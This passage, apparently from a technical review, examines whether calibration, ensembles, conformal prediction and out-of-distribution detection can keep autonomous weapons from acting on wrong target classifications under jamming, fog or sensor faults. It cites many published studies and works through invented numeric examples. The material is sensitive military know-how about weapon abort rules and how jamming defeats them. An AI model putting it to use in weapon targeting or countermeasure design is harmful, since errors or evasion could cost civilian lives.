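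Average confidence also fell with the SNR in the test by Shi and colleagues. The open issue is whether it falls as far as accuracy does, and their measure can't resolve it. They rescaled the network's three largest probabilities to add up to one, giving $\tilde{p}_1$, $\tilde{p}_2$ and $\tilde{p}_3$, and calculated

$$w = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\tilde{p}_i \ln \tilde{p}_i$$

The score $w$ is 1 if one class has all the probability and 0 if all three classes are equally likely. Probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% give a $w$ of about 0.44, whereas the usual measure of confidence, the highest class probability, would be 80%. The score is therefore not on the same scale as accuracy, and subtracting one from the other would not measure overconfidence.

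Yang and Sahay (2025), in *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification*, say that single networks are often overconfident even when they are wrong, and that low SNR is one of the conditions that make this worse. To reduce it, they propose ensembles, groups of networks whose predictions are combined. They treat answers above 80% confidence as a sign of overconfidence, but such answers aren't enough to show it, because a network that is right 95% of the time should be more than 80% confident on most signals.

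The two accounts are compatible, because confidence can fall and still be too high. If accuracy drops to 10% and average confidence to 40%, the network is badly calibrated, yet an 80% threshold would probably block most of its answers. The more dangerous range may be at higher SNR, where the signal is strong enough to produce a confident answer but too weak to make it reliable. Average confidence doesn't show where this range is, so designers of an abort rule need to know the share of wrong answers above its threshold at each SNR.

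Speech recognition offers a partial substitute, since *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) breaks calibration down by SNR. Between −5 and 10 dB, the network's expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.04, and about 5% of its output counted as overconfident. Both rose as the noise grew stronger:

| SNR | ECE | Overconfident share |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to 10 dB | 0.036 to 0.041 | about 5% |
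| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 8.1% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 12.7% |

Heavy noise more than doubled the share of output counted as overconfident, but that share remained below half. At moderate noise, between −5 and 0 dB, a correction cut the overconfident share from 5.1% to 3.8% but doubled the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.038 to 0.076, perhaps because it lowered confidence in correct answers too much. Speech differs enough from radar and radio that these figures don't apply to them, but the pattern is worth testing for there.

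Even poorly calibrated confidence can be useful if it tends to be lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. Nourolahi and Ghasemi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Task Learning for Joint Modulation Recognition and SINR Estimation*, tested a network on a simulated radio channel absent from its training data. Rejecting the network's least certain answers lowered the error rate among the rest. Their uncertainty score combined the spread of the class probabilities with the network's own uncertainty about signal quality, so a plain softmax threshold might do worse. They simulated only four modulations, and the unfamiliar channel distorted the signals by reflection and fading, not by jamming.

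### Cameras and lidar in bad weather

A camera-based detector has to find objects as well as classify them, so its confidence can be wrong in more ways than a classifier's. Researchers have adapted the ECE to measure this. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) uses two versions to test detectors for self-driving cars. One, the detection ECE, replaces accuracy in the ordinary formula with precision, the share of reported objects that match a real one.

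The location-aware version replaces precision with a score for position. The score is 1 when the reported centre is correct and falls linearly to 0 at an error of 2 metres. Suppose a detector reports 100 objects at 90% confidence, 90 of them are real, and each of those 90 is reported 1 metre out of place. Its confidence equals its precision, so the gap is 0 under the precision-based measure. Under the location-aware measure, the real objects score 0.5 each and the false ones score 0, so the average score is 0.45 and the gap is also 0.45. A weapon that steers towards the centre of a detection needs the location-aware check.

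Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera-based detector and one based on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They used driving data, with corruptions such as snow, excessive brightness and lost lidar beams. Standard recalibration, which adjusts confidence after training, worked on normal data but didn't adapt to the corrupted data because it applies the same correction to every input. They got better results with a correction that depends on how closely an object's features resemble those of correct detections from training.

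Neither measure counts objects that the detector fails to report. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a study by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector was trained on one set of road images and tested on another. At the chosen confidence threshold, most of its errors were missed objects. An abort rule has no confidence value to check for a missed object, so better calibration of the reported detections wouldn't protect civilians the detector missed in fog.

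The same review describes an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues with foggy street scenes. They recalibrated a detector with isotonic regression, which learns from labelled examples how to map each confidence to the observed accuracy without changing the order of the scores. Calibration improved, but the detector still located objects less accurately in fog. This would partly help a weapon, because its abort rule could act on an accurate low confidence. However, both studies set their thresholds on normal data, so neither can guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions.

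Distribution shift can make a detector overconfident or underconfident. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used on different kinds of images from those they were trained on, reports both errors, which can vary with the class, the size of the object and the region of the image. A single correction for the whole detector could therefore reduce overconfidence about trucks while making it underconfident about people.

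Degraded input doesn't always ruin calibration. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) tested networks that label land cover from a satellite photograph and a radar image. The best-calibrated network's confidence stayed close to its accuracy even in cloudy areas. Radar passes through cloud, so the network still had useful information about the ground. This supports giving a perception system a second sensor that the same weather or jammer can't disable, although several of the other networks had the same two inputs and were less well calibrated.

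A robustness test that measures only how well a network separates the classes can miss a loss of calibration. *CRS-Bench* (2026) corrupted medical images and measured the loss of both class separation and calibration across 43 combinations. The correlation between the two losses was 0.63, so one accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the other. Some networks still ranked the classes well while their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about 0.1. Medical images differ greatly from a weapon's sensor data, but class separation and calibration are distinct properties of any classifier, so a weapon that passes an accuracy test in fog could still have poorly calibrated confidence under those conditions.

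### Synthetic aperture radar

Studies of target recognition with synthetic aperture radar (SAR) have mostly examined degraded images and calibration separately. Many use MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles.

*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and measures accuracy at angles up to 45 degrees, a change of viewpoint similar to the one in the 2021 Air Force test. To test the effect of noise, it adds random Gaussian values to the finished images at set SNRs, as earlier studies typically did. A real jammer's energy enters the raw echoes before the radar turns them into an image, and the processing can spread it into bands or patches. A network that works well under evenly distributed noise may react differently to these patterns.

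*Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares calibration methods on MSTAR, using between 10% and 100% of the training data. The paper describes distribution shift as a significant challenge for calibration, especially when training data are scarce. However, the comparison varies the amount of training data but not the quality of the test images, so it can't show how confidence responds to jamming.

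The field's evaluation criteria may help explain the separation. Zhou and colleagues list accuracy, adaptability, robustness and efficiency as the four criteria for evaluating such a system, but not calibrated confidence. A developer could meet all four without checking whether the network's errors would trigger an abort rule.

### How little covers fielded weapons

None of these studies tested a fielded weapon, and none reports confidence under real jamming. The closest military figures are the published data on Maven, which give accuracy in bad weather but not confidence, and Simpson's account of the 2021 test, which gives both for a change of sensor and viewpoint but not for jamming. Armed forces and manufacturers may have measured confidence under jamming and kept the results secret. Without public data, outsiders can't estimate $P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{wrong})$ for any jammed weapon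 now in service.

| Study | Sensor | Degradation | Accuracy | Confidence | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zang and colleagues | Sea-surveillance radar | Changing sea clutter | Fell sharply in some recordings | Error estimates missed by 32 to 38 points (BMAE) | Absent |
| Zhao and colleagues | Aircraft-recognition radar | Noise and jamming, both at −10 dB | About 76% | Not reported | Simulated |
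| Shi and colleagues | Radio receiver | Noise, SNR from −20 to 18 dB | 63% on average | Fell as noise rose | Absent |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues | Camera and lidar | Snow, brightness, lost beams | Measured as precision at each confidence level | Standard recalibration failed to adapt | Absent |
| *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* | Satellite camera with radar | Cloud | Compared with confidence | Close to accuracy for the best-calibrated network | Absent |
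| *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration* | SAR | None, but less training data | Compared with confidence | Depended on the calibration method | Absent |

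## What can uncertainty estimates recover?

Designers can change how a network is trained, or add a calculation to its output, so that its confidence falls when its answers become unreliable. In a weapon, this is meant to lower $P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{wrong})$, the probability that an error passes every check. Whether it works under jamming depends partly on which kind of uncertainty the method measures.

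### Noise in the data and gaps in the training

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. If noise hides so much of a radar echo that a truck and a launcher look the same, a classifier can only guess, however many examples it trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) traces it to limited, biased or incomplete training data, so designers can reduce it by collecting better data.

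Noise jamming should raise aleatoric uncertainty, because the input contains less information about the target. If the training data included no such noise, epistemic uncertainty should rise too. A new kind of structured interference should mainly raise epistemic uncertainty, because the network has not been trained on such input.

A good deception may not raise uncertainty estimates, because a false echo that closely matches a real one is both clear and familiar. Designers could add decoys to the training data, but the right output for an echo that could be real or false would then depend on how often such echoes are false, which the enemy decides in a war.

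### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's confidence with a single number, the temperature $T$. The network divides its scores by $T$ before it applies the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The designer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest average loss, $-\ln p$, on labelled data held out from training. In the earlier example, scores of 5, 2 and 1 gave "launcher" a confidence of 94%. With $T = 2$ the confidence falls to 74%. The answer stays the same, because dividing every score by $T$ doesn't change which is highest.

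The method works only if the same correction suits every input. Suppose answers with these scores are right 74% of the time on clean inputs but only 40% of the time on jammed ones. With $T = 2$ the network's confidence is 74% in both cases, and no single value of $T$ would be right for both.

Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, tested temperature scaling and two more elaborate corrections on an image classifier, using images that differed from its training data. After each correction, the classifier still gave many wrong answers with high confidence. Their own method lowered the confidence of many errors by adding a class for inputs that the network has probably misclassified, but it has to learn from labelled examples of the new conditions. For a weapon, those would be recordings made under the enemy's jamming, with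 the true targets known.

### Ensembles and disagreement

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, usually with the same design, trained from different random starting weights. The system averages their probabilities and can also measure how much their predictions differ.

The usual measure of disagreement builds on entropy, which describes how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

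Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and $\ln K$ if all $K$ classes are equally likely. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. For an ensemble of $B$ members with probabilities $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(B)}$, the disagreement is the mutual information, for which Ulmer and Cinà give the formula

$$I = \underbrace{H\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} p^{(b)}\right)}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\!\left(p^{(b)}\right)}_{\text{noise in the data}}$$

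The subtraction is meant to leave only epistemic uncertainty. Suppose there are two classes, launcher and truck:

| Members' probability of "launcher" | Average | Total (nats) | Noise in the data (nats) | Disagreement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half give 0.99, half give 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All give 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| All give 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

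If half the members give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the disagreement of about 0.64 nats is close to the maximum for two classes, and the average confidence of 50% would also fall below an ordinary confidence threshold. If all members give 0.50, the input is ambiguous but the disagreement is zero. An abort rule that checked only disagreement would accept this input, so the rule should also check the total uncertainty or the average confidence.

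If every ensemble member assigns 0.99 to the same wrong class when the target is a truck, every measure of uncertainty is low and the error goes undetected. The table would have the same entries if the answer were correct.

An ensemble therefore helps only if its members make different mistakes. Random starting weights provide some variety, but the members usually share training data, labels and the sensor. If input normalisation removes the rise in power that would reveal a jammer, every member loses that information.

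### Sampling the weights of one network

Bayesian methods treat the network's weights as uncertain. Given training data $\mathcal{D}$, the prediction is an average over all possible weights $\theta$, each weighted by how plausible the data make it:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a practical neural network. Designers instead replace the distribution of weights with a simpler one, draw samples of the weights from it and average the resulting predictions. Monte Carlo dropout is a version of this method that takes relatively little computation. It runs the same input through the network several times and randomly switches off part of the network each time. The system can then measure disagreement between the samples with the same formula as for an ensemble.

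This assumes that the samples will differ when the input is unfamiliar. Ulmer and Cinà cite research suggesting that these approximations tend to stay within one cluster of plausible weights, whereas ensemble members are often spread across several. The samples may then be too similar to produce different predictions for a jammed input.

Ulmer and Cinà also extended their proof about a single growing input value to ensembles and sampled networks. As the value grows without limit, the average confidence, the variance between members, the total entropy and the mutual information each settle at a fixed level. They conclude that these methods can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, but the theorem doesn't establish this because it doesn't determine the level, and uncertainty could settle high enough to trigger an alarm. In their two-dimensional tests, the problem was less apparent in an ensemble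 whose training encouraged its members to differ. Real sensors also limit how large an input can become. Under its conditions, the theorem does rule out uncertainty that always keeps rising as an input moves further from the training data.

### Fifteen networks for radio signals

Yang and Sahay tested an ensemble on identifying the modulation of radio signals. They trained 15 networks with the same four-layer convolutional design and compared the ensemble with a single such network and a Bayesian network. One dataset contained simulated signals with 11 modulations and SNRs from −10 to 20 dB. The other contained signals recorded over the air, with 24 modulations and SNRs from −20 to 18 dB. They used 80% of the signals at each SNR for training and the rest for testing.

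The ensemble had the highest accuracy overall. It also had the best average loss and Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label), both of which penalise confidence in wrong answers. Yang and Sahay present these results as graphs and give few values in the text, so the size of the gain is hard to state precisely. The ensemble was tested at the same noise levels that its training data covered.

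They also calculated an interval around each probability from the spread of the individual predictions. With standard deviation $S$ across $B$ predictions, its width is

$$w = 2z\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{B}}$$

where $z$ depends on the chosen confidence level. At −10 dB, most of the Bayesian network's wrong answers had intervals close to zero, while the ensemble's were wider. Yang and Sahay interpret the narrow intervals as overconfidence.

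That interpretation is doubtful, because the width measures disagreement between samples. If every sample from the Bayesian network assigns 10% probability to each of ten modulations, the intervals have zero width although the network is as uncertain as it can be. The Bayesian network gave fewer answers above 80% confidence than the other two systems, so some of its narrow intervals may have come from samples that agreed on a low probability, as in the table's example where all members give 0.50.

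Yang and Sahay created out-of-distribution inputs with adversarial perturbations, which are optimised disturbances like those Maroto and colleagues also applied to radio signals. In one test, the perturbation had about three times the power of the noise. The ensemble stayed more accurate than the single network, but the researchers reported only accuracy for these inputs, so the test doesn't show whether uncertainty rose when the ensemble was wrong. Jamming can also be far more powerful than these perturbations and can disturb the input of all 15 members at once. If the researchers calculated each perturbation from only one member, as their formula suggests, the other 14 could have outvoted that member.

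### Calibration under real changes of equipment and place

A 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues is the standard early reference on calibration under distribution shift. Many later studies tested new methods on standard sets of artificially corrupted photographs, but results on these don't always carry over to real changes in conditions.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks, from recognising animals to reading mammograms, and tested them after natural changes such as a different scanner, hospital or location. A change of scanner resembles the change of sensor in the Air Force test that Simpson described.

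Ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction the researchers used with them. Correcting each member before averaging worked better on shifted data than correcting the average. Networks that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, were considerably better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. Ensembles of networks that started from foundation models gave the best results. Methods designed for shifted data did not necessarily improve much on simpler ones.

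For a single network, the most effective step was to add a few images unrelated to the task when fitting the correction. With ensembles, however, this worsened the trade-off between calibration on familiar data and on shifted data. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. In a weapon, that could lead to more needless aborts on a clear day if the network is underconfident, or more confident errors if it is overconfident.

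The study supports ensembles as a sensible default, but it included no jamming or radar data. A jammer also differs from a new scanner because it is used deliberately to cause errors.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates its uncertainty in a single pass. In the common version for classification, it outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each class instead of a softmax probability. The probabilities and the uncertainty $u$ are then

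$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{K}(e_j + 1)$$

With three classes and no evidence, each class gets a probability of 33% and $u$ is 1. With evidence of 9 for every class, each class still gets 33%, but $u$ is 0.1. The network can thus distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly split evidence, which a softmax can't do. Evidence of 27 for launcher and none for the others gives launcher a probability of 93%, again with $u = 0.1$.

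The method relies on the network to produce little evidence for unfamiliar inputs. But this evidence is a learned output, like a softmax score, and ordinary training data contain no examples of an unknown jammer. If the network maps a jammed input to the same features as a launcher, it also assigns both the same evidence.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. The split version works as follows:

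1. The designer takes $n$ labelled examples that the network didn't train on, called the calibration set, and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability of its true class.
2. The designer chooses a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat{q}$.
3. For a new input, the system outputs every class with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$.

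With 99 examples and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 30%. Outputs of 94%, 5% and 2% then give the set {launcher}, while 50%, 45% and 5% give {launcher, truck}. An abort rule can treat any set with more than one class as "no answer".

For a new input $X$ with true class $Y$ and output set $C(X)$, the guarantee is

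$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee holds for any network, even a poor one, if the new example and the calibration examples are exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines examples as exchangeable when their joint distribution stays the same after they are reordered. Apart from ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of having a rank of 90 or less.

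This argument can fail under jamming. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that when inputs come from a different distribution, the sets can contain the true class less often than promised. Suppose a jammed network assigns "empty ground" a probability of 98% on every image, but half the images contain a launcher. The network gives "launcher" at most 2%, so every set is {empty ground}. Only half the sets contain the true class, instead of 90%, and the abort rule never triggers because each set has just one class.

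In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee held on familiar data but failed when the type of images or the mix of classes changed. The mix matters because the guarantee is an average across all images. If 90% of the calibration images show empty ground, the sets can reach 90% coverage by always including the right answer for empty ground and never for a launcher. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural shift. On the worst tasks, the scores were much higher than in calibration, and the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.68 to 0.96, where 1 means no overlap.

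Researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to shifted data. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests this with changes in contrast, brightness and position combined with added noise. One of its methods missed its coverage target on handwritten digits at a high level of disturbance. The paper also derives a bound that needs no labels from the new conditions. It estimates this bound by comparing the features of clean and disturbed versions of the same images. A designer can produce such pairs for simulated jamming, but not for a jammer whose signal is unknown.

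A weapon's own behaviour may cause a further shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that changing the control rules can alter the distribution of future scores and invalidate the guarantee. A drone that flies closer whenever its answer is uncertain would collect images that differ from those in its calibration set.

Even without jamming, the guarantee has another limit. It applies to the miss rate across all sets, but a weapon would act only on sets with one class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sets miss the true class, as a 10% miss rate permits. If 500 of the sets have one class and 80 of those are wrong, the weapon acts on a wrong answer 16% of the time.

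### Abstention and the risk–coverage curve

All these methods produce a score that a system can use to abstain, that is, to refuse an answer when its evidence is too weak. Engineers judge such a score with a risk–coverage curve. For a given threshold,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers accepted}}{\text{all inputs}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{accepted answers that are wrong}}{\text{answers accepted}}$$

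Coverage here is the share of inputs that the system answers, whereas in conformal prediction it usually means the share of prediction sets that contain the true class. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the risk if the score is useful. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the risk stays close to the overall error rate however many answers the system rejects.

A designer might choose a threshold on clean data and then meet jamming, as in this invented example with 1,000 inputs in each condition:

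| Condition | Wrong before abstention | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Coverage | Risk | $P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{wrong})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 700 | 14 | 70% | 2% | 14% |
| Jammed | 500 | 300 | 90 | 30% | 30% | 18% |

The threshold catches errors almost as well under jamming, letting 18% of them through instead of 14%. But there are five times as many errors, so the weapon would act on 90 wrong answers instead of 14, and nearly a third of the answers it accepts would be wrong. A curve measured on clean data therefore can't justify a threshold for jammed conditions. The designer needs a separate curve for each kind and strength of jamming the weapon might encounter, but no such curve exists for unknown jamming.

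### Ensembles and evidential learning on automotive radar

Kulkarni and Reddy (2026), in *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets*, compared an ensemble of three networks with an evidential network under heavy noise and sensor faults. These conditions are closer to jamming than those in the image tests, although all the radar data were simulated and none included a jammer. The networks had to determine how many vehicles (zero, one or two) were in a small region, and the direction of each.

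On familiar data, the ensemble's direction estimate was within 5 degrees in 87% of cases with one vehicle and 80% with two, compared with 68% and 74% for the evidential network. A further test moved the vehicles to 80 metres, slightly beyond the training range, at an SNR of −18 dB. A harder version also distorted the signal's phase and smeared it across neighbouring cells. The ensemble's standard deviation, its own estimate of how far off it might be, was about 4 to 10 degrees on familiar data and reached 80 degrees on the most disturbed data, which is the kind of increase an abort rule needs.

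How often the response would come when needed is harder to tell, because of how Kulkarni and Reddy define risk. For two vehicles with estimated directions $\theta_i$, true directions $g_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$, their formula is

$$\text{Risk} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(|\theta_i - g_i|^2 + \sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The risk is 113 degrees if both estimates are 80 degrees off with standard deviations of zero, and also if both are exactly right with standard deviations of 80 degrees. So a confident error, which an abort rule can't catch, gets the same score as excessive caution, which only causes an abort.

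By this measure, the ensemble had a smaller area under its risk–coverage curve on familiar data (9.2 degrees against 17.9) but a slightly larger one on disturbed data (37.3 against 33.5). The ensemble's own warnings increase the area, so the larger value doesn't show that the ensemble is less safe.

Kulkarni and Reddy also replaced up to 8 of the radar's 16 channels with noise, and used the risk to separate damaged inputs from intact ones. The AUROC was 0.974 to 0.991 for the evidential network and 0.941 to 0.959 for the ensemble. However, a radar in use couldn't compute the risk, because the formula requires the true directions. They don't report how well the standard deviation alone separates the inputs, or how many large errors had a small standard deviation, both of which would be more relevant to an abort rule.

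### Cost on board

The methods differ greatly in how much computing they need. The table compares them with a single ordinary network, using 15 ensemble members or samples where a method needs several:

| Method | Passes per input | Stored weights | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 × | One division per class |
| Deep ensemble | 15 | 15 × | Averaging |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 15 | 1 × | Averaging |
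| Bayesian network with a mean and a spread for each weight | 15 | About 2 × | Random sampling and averaging |
| Evidential network | 1 | About 1 × | A few sums |
| Conformal prediction | 1 | 1 × | One comparison per class |

If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 0.6 metres during one pass and 9 metres during 15 passes in sequence. Running the ensemble members in parallel avoids the delay but needs more hardware and power. Kulkarni and Reddy tested networks with only about 42,000 weights each, so storing three was easy, but they still recommend the ensemble for vehicles with a powerful central computer and the evidential network for small embedded devices. A small drone is closer to an embedded device, so its designers may have to use a smaller ensemble or a method that needs less computation.

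### Scores that an attacker can manipulate

An adversary may target the uncertainty score as well as the answer. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) tested four uncertainty estimation methods, including deep ensembles, on images unrelated to the training data. Slight changes made the methods confident about images they would otherwise have rejected. Training the ensemble to resist ordinary adversarial inputs did not prevent this.

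Zeng and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full access to the network and its exact input, access a jammer would rarely have. Even so, the result shows that a method can perform well on unfamiliar images and still fail against an adversary. All four methods calculate their uncertainty from the same input as their answer, so whoever controls that input can influence both.

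## What can out-of-distribution detection recover?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores how much an input differs from the training data and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. An uncertainty estimate instead measures doubt about which class is right. In principle, a weapon with OOD detection could therefore reject a jammed frame even if its classifier assigns a 99% probability that the frame shows a launcher. Designers can build most of these detectors without examples of jamming, but they need such examples to test whether a detector works.

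### How detectors score an input

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, the maximum softmax probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed rejecting inputs for which it is low. In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. A rule that aborts when confidence falls below 80% would probably have let most of this noise through. But confidence was usually even higher on real digits, so a randomly chosen digit scored above a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time. Confidence that is far too high as a probability can therefore still help to sort inputs, if the designer sets the threshold high enough.

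The energy score uses the network's raw scores $z_k$ before the softmax discards their overall level:

$$L(x) = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The detector rejects inputs with a low $L$. In the earlier example, class scores of 5, 2 and 1 gave "launcher" a confidence of 94%, and so did scores of −5, −8 and −9. The energy score separates the two cases because $L$ is 5.07 for the first set and −4.93 for the second. The detector fails when interference resembles a trained class closely enough to produce high raw scores.

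Another family measures distance in feature space. Let $h(x)$ be the features that the network computes from an input, $\mu_c$ the average features of class $c$ in training, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features around these averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

$$d^2(x) = \min_c\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\mathsf{T}}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

This score has the same form as the innovation gate in a tracker. But a network's features need not be Gaussian, so designers usually set the threshold from held-out examples instead of a chi-square table. Feature collapse can also make this score fail.

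Detectors can also use a separate model of the normal data, independent of the classifier. An autoencoder compresses an input $x$ into a short code and rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$. If trained only on normal data, it should rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so the detector rejects inputs with a large reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$. A generative model can instead estimate the probability density $p(x)$ of normal data, and the detector rejects inputs with a low density.

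A detector that flags only inputs with low density under a model of normal data can miss a dead sensor. Suppose a normal frame consists of 1,000 independent values from a standard normal distribution. The squares of these values sum to about 1,000 in a typical frame. A dead sensor outputs only zeros, so its sum is 0, and a perfectly accurate model gives its frame a density about $e^{500}$ times that of a typical frame. The detector would accept this frame, even though a working sensor would practically never produce it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue more generally that detection requires comparing $p(x)$, the density of $x$ under the normal distribution of inputs, with its density under the distribution of abnormal inputs, which a model of normal data can't supply.

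Designers can supply the missing half by training on example outliers. In outlier exposure, the network trains on normal examples $(x, y)$ and outliers $x'$ together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[-\ln p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on an outlier, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A variant trains a separate classifier to tell outliers from normal data. If both are equally common in its training, its output gives the ratio of the two densities:

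$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{P(\text{out} \mid x)}{1 - P(\text{out} \mid x)}$$

An output of 90% means that the input is nine times as likely under the outlier distribution as under the normal one. No other test catches more outliers at the same false-alarm rate, provided that the training outliers have the same distribution as real ones. Without assuming this, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) trained a detector on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used an evidential network so that the estimate would reflect how poorly the pasted objects represent real ones. At a setting that found most of the unknown objects, the detector had an average false-positive rate of 2.5% on five driving benchmarks. Those benchmarks test for strange objects on the road,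 not for degraded images.

### Two ways to grade a detector

Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random normal input as more familiar than a random outlier. This measure averages the detector's performance over all possible thresholds, but a weapon uses only one.

The false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, is measured at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of normal inputs. It is the share of outliers that this threshold also accepts. Normal inputs count as the positives, so a "false positive" here is an accepted outlier, which for an abort rule means a missed alarm. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested on noise images had an FPR95 of 82%.

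Detectors can have the same AUROC but very different false acceptance rates. In *FARE*, Kahya, Sivrikaya and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise five people's faces from the echoes of a small 60 GHz radar 25 centimetres away, then tested whether it could reject eleven strangers. Two of the five known faces had the same AUROC, 96.6%, but the detector accepted 15.2% of the strangers' frames for one and 0.1% for the other.

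### Results on radar data

Kahya and colleagues trained the classifier, froze it, and attached small autoencoders to its successive layers. They trained the autoencoders on known faces only and used the total reconstruction error as the score. The overall AUROC was 96.9% and the FPR95 was 19.5%, compared with 89.8% and 25.0% with an autoencoder at the first layer only. The extra layers therefore raised AUROC by 7.1 percentage points and reduced the rate of missed alarms (FPR95) by 5.5.

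Ordinary confidence did much worse on the same data. The researchers trained a standard network that identified the known faces with 99.15% accuracy and scored its inputs by maximum softmax probability. The AUROC was between 26% and 45%, depending on the known face. An AUROC below 50% means that strangers tended to get higher confidence than the people the network had trained on. Reversing the score would have helped, but a designer without recordings of strangers would have had no reason to do so, because the network's high accuracy on known faces did not reveal the problem.

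The outliers in this test were unfamiliar people, and the radar worked normally throughout. The test by Zhao and colleagues has the same limitation, because its simulated jamming affected known and unknown aircraft alike.

*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) adapts a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images, to detect outliers in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. The detector compares the model's output for an image with its output for a flipped, rotated or shifted copy, after reversing the change. The two outputs should nearly agree on familiar images and differ on others. Rouzoumka and colleagues report that the resulting score strongly separated targets from background clutter, even though the model had been trained on ordinary photographs. However, their test treats clutter as normal and targets as outliers, so a weapon that used this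 score to abort would do so whenever it found a target. An abort rule needs a different test, of whether a detector accepts both targets and clutter but rejects corrupted images of either.

### Thirty frames a second

A detector with an FPR95 of about 20% can still raise too many false alarms on a weapon, because it has to judge every frame from the camera or radar. If it wrongly rejects 5% of normal frames and the sensor delivers 30 frames a second, it raises $0.05 \times 30 = 1.5$ false alarms a second, or 90 a minute. If every alarm caused an abort, the weapon could hardly complete a mission. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would mean rejecting only one normal frame in 108,000, and a threshold that lenient would also let many more jammed frames through.

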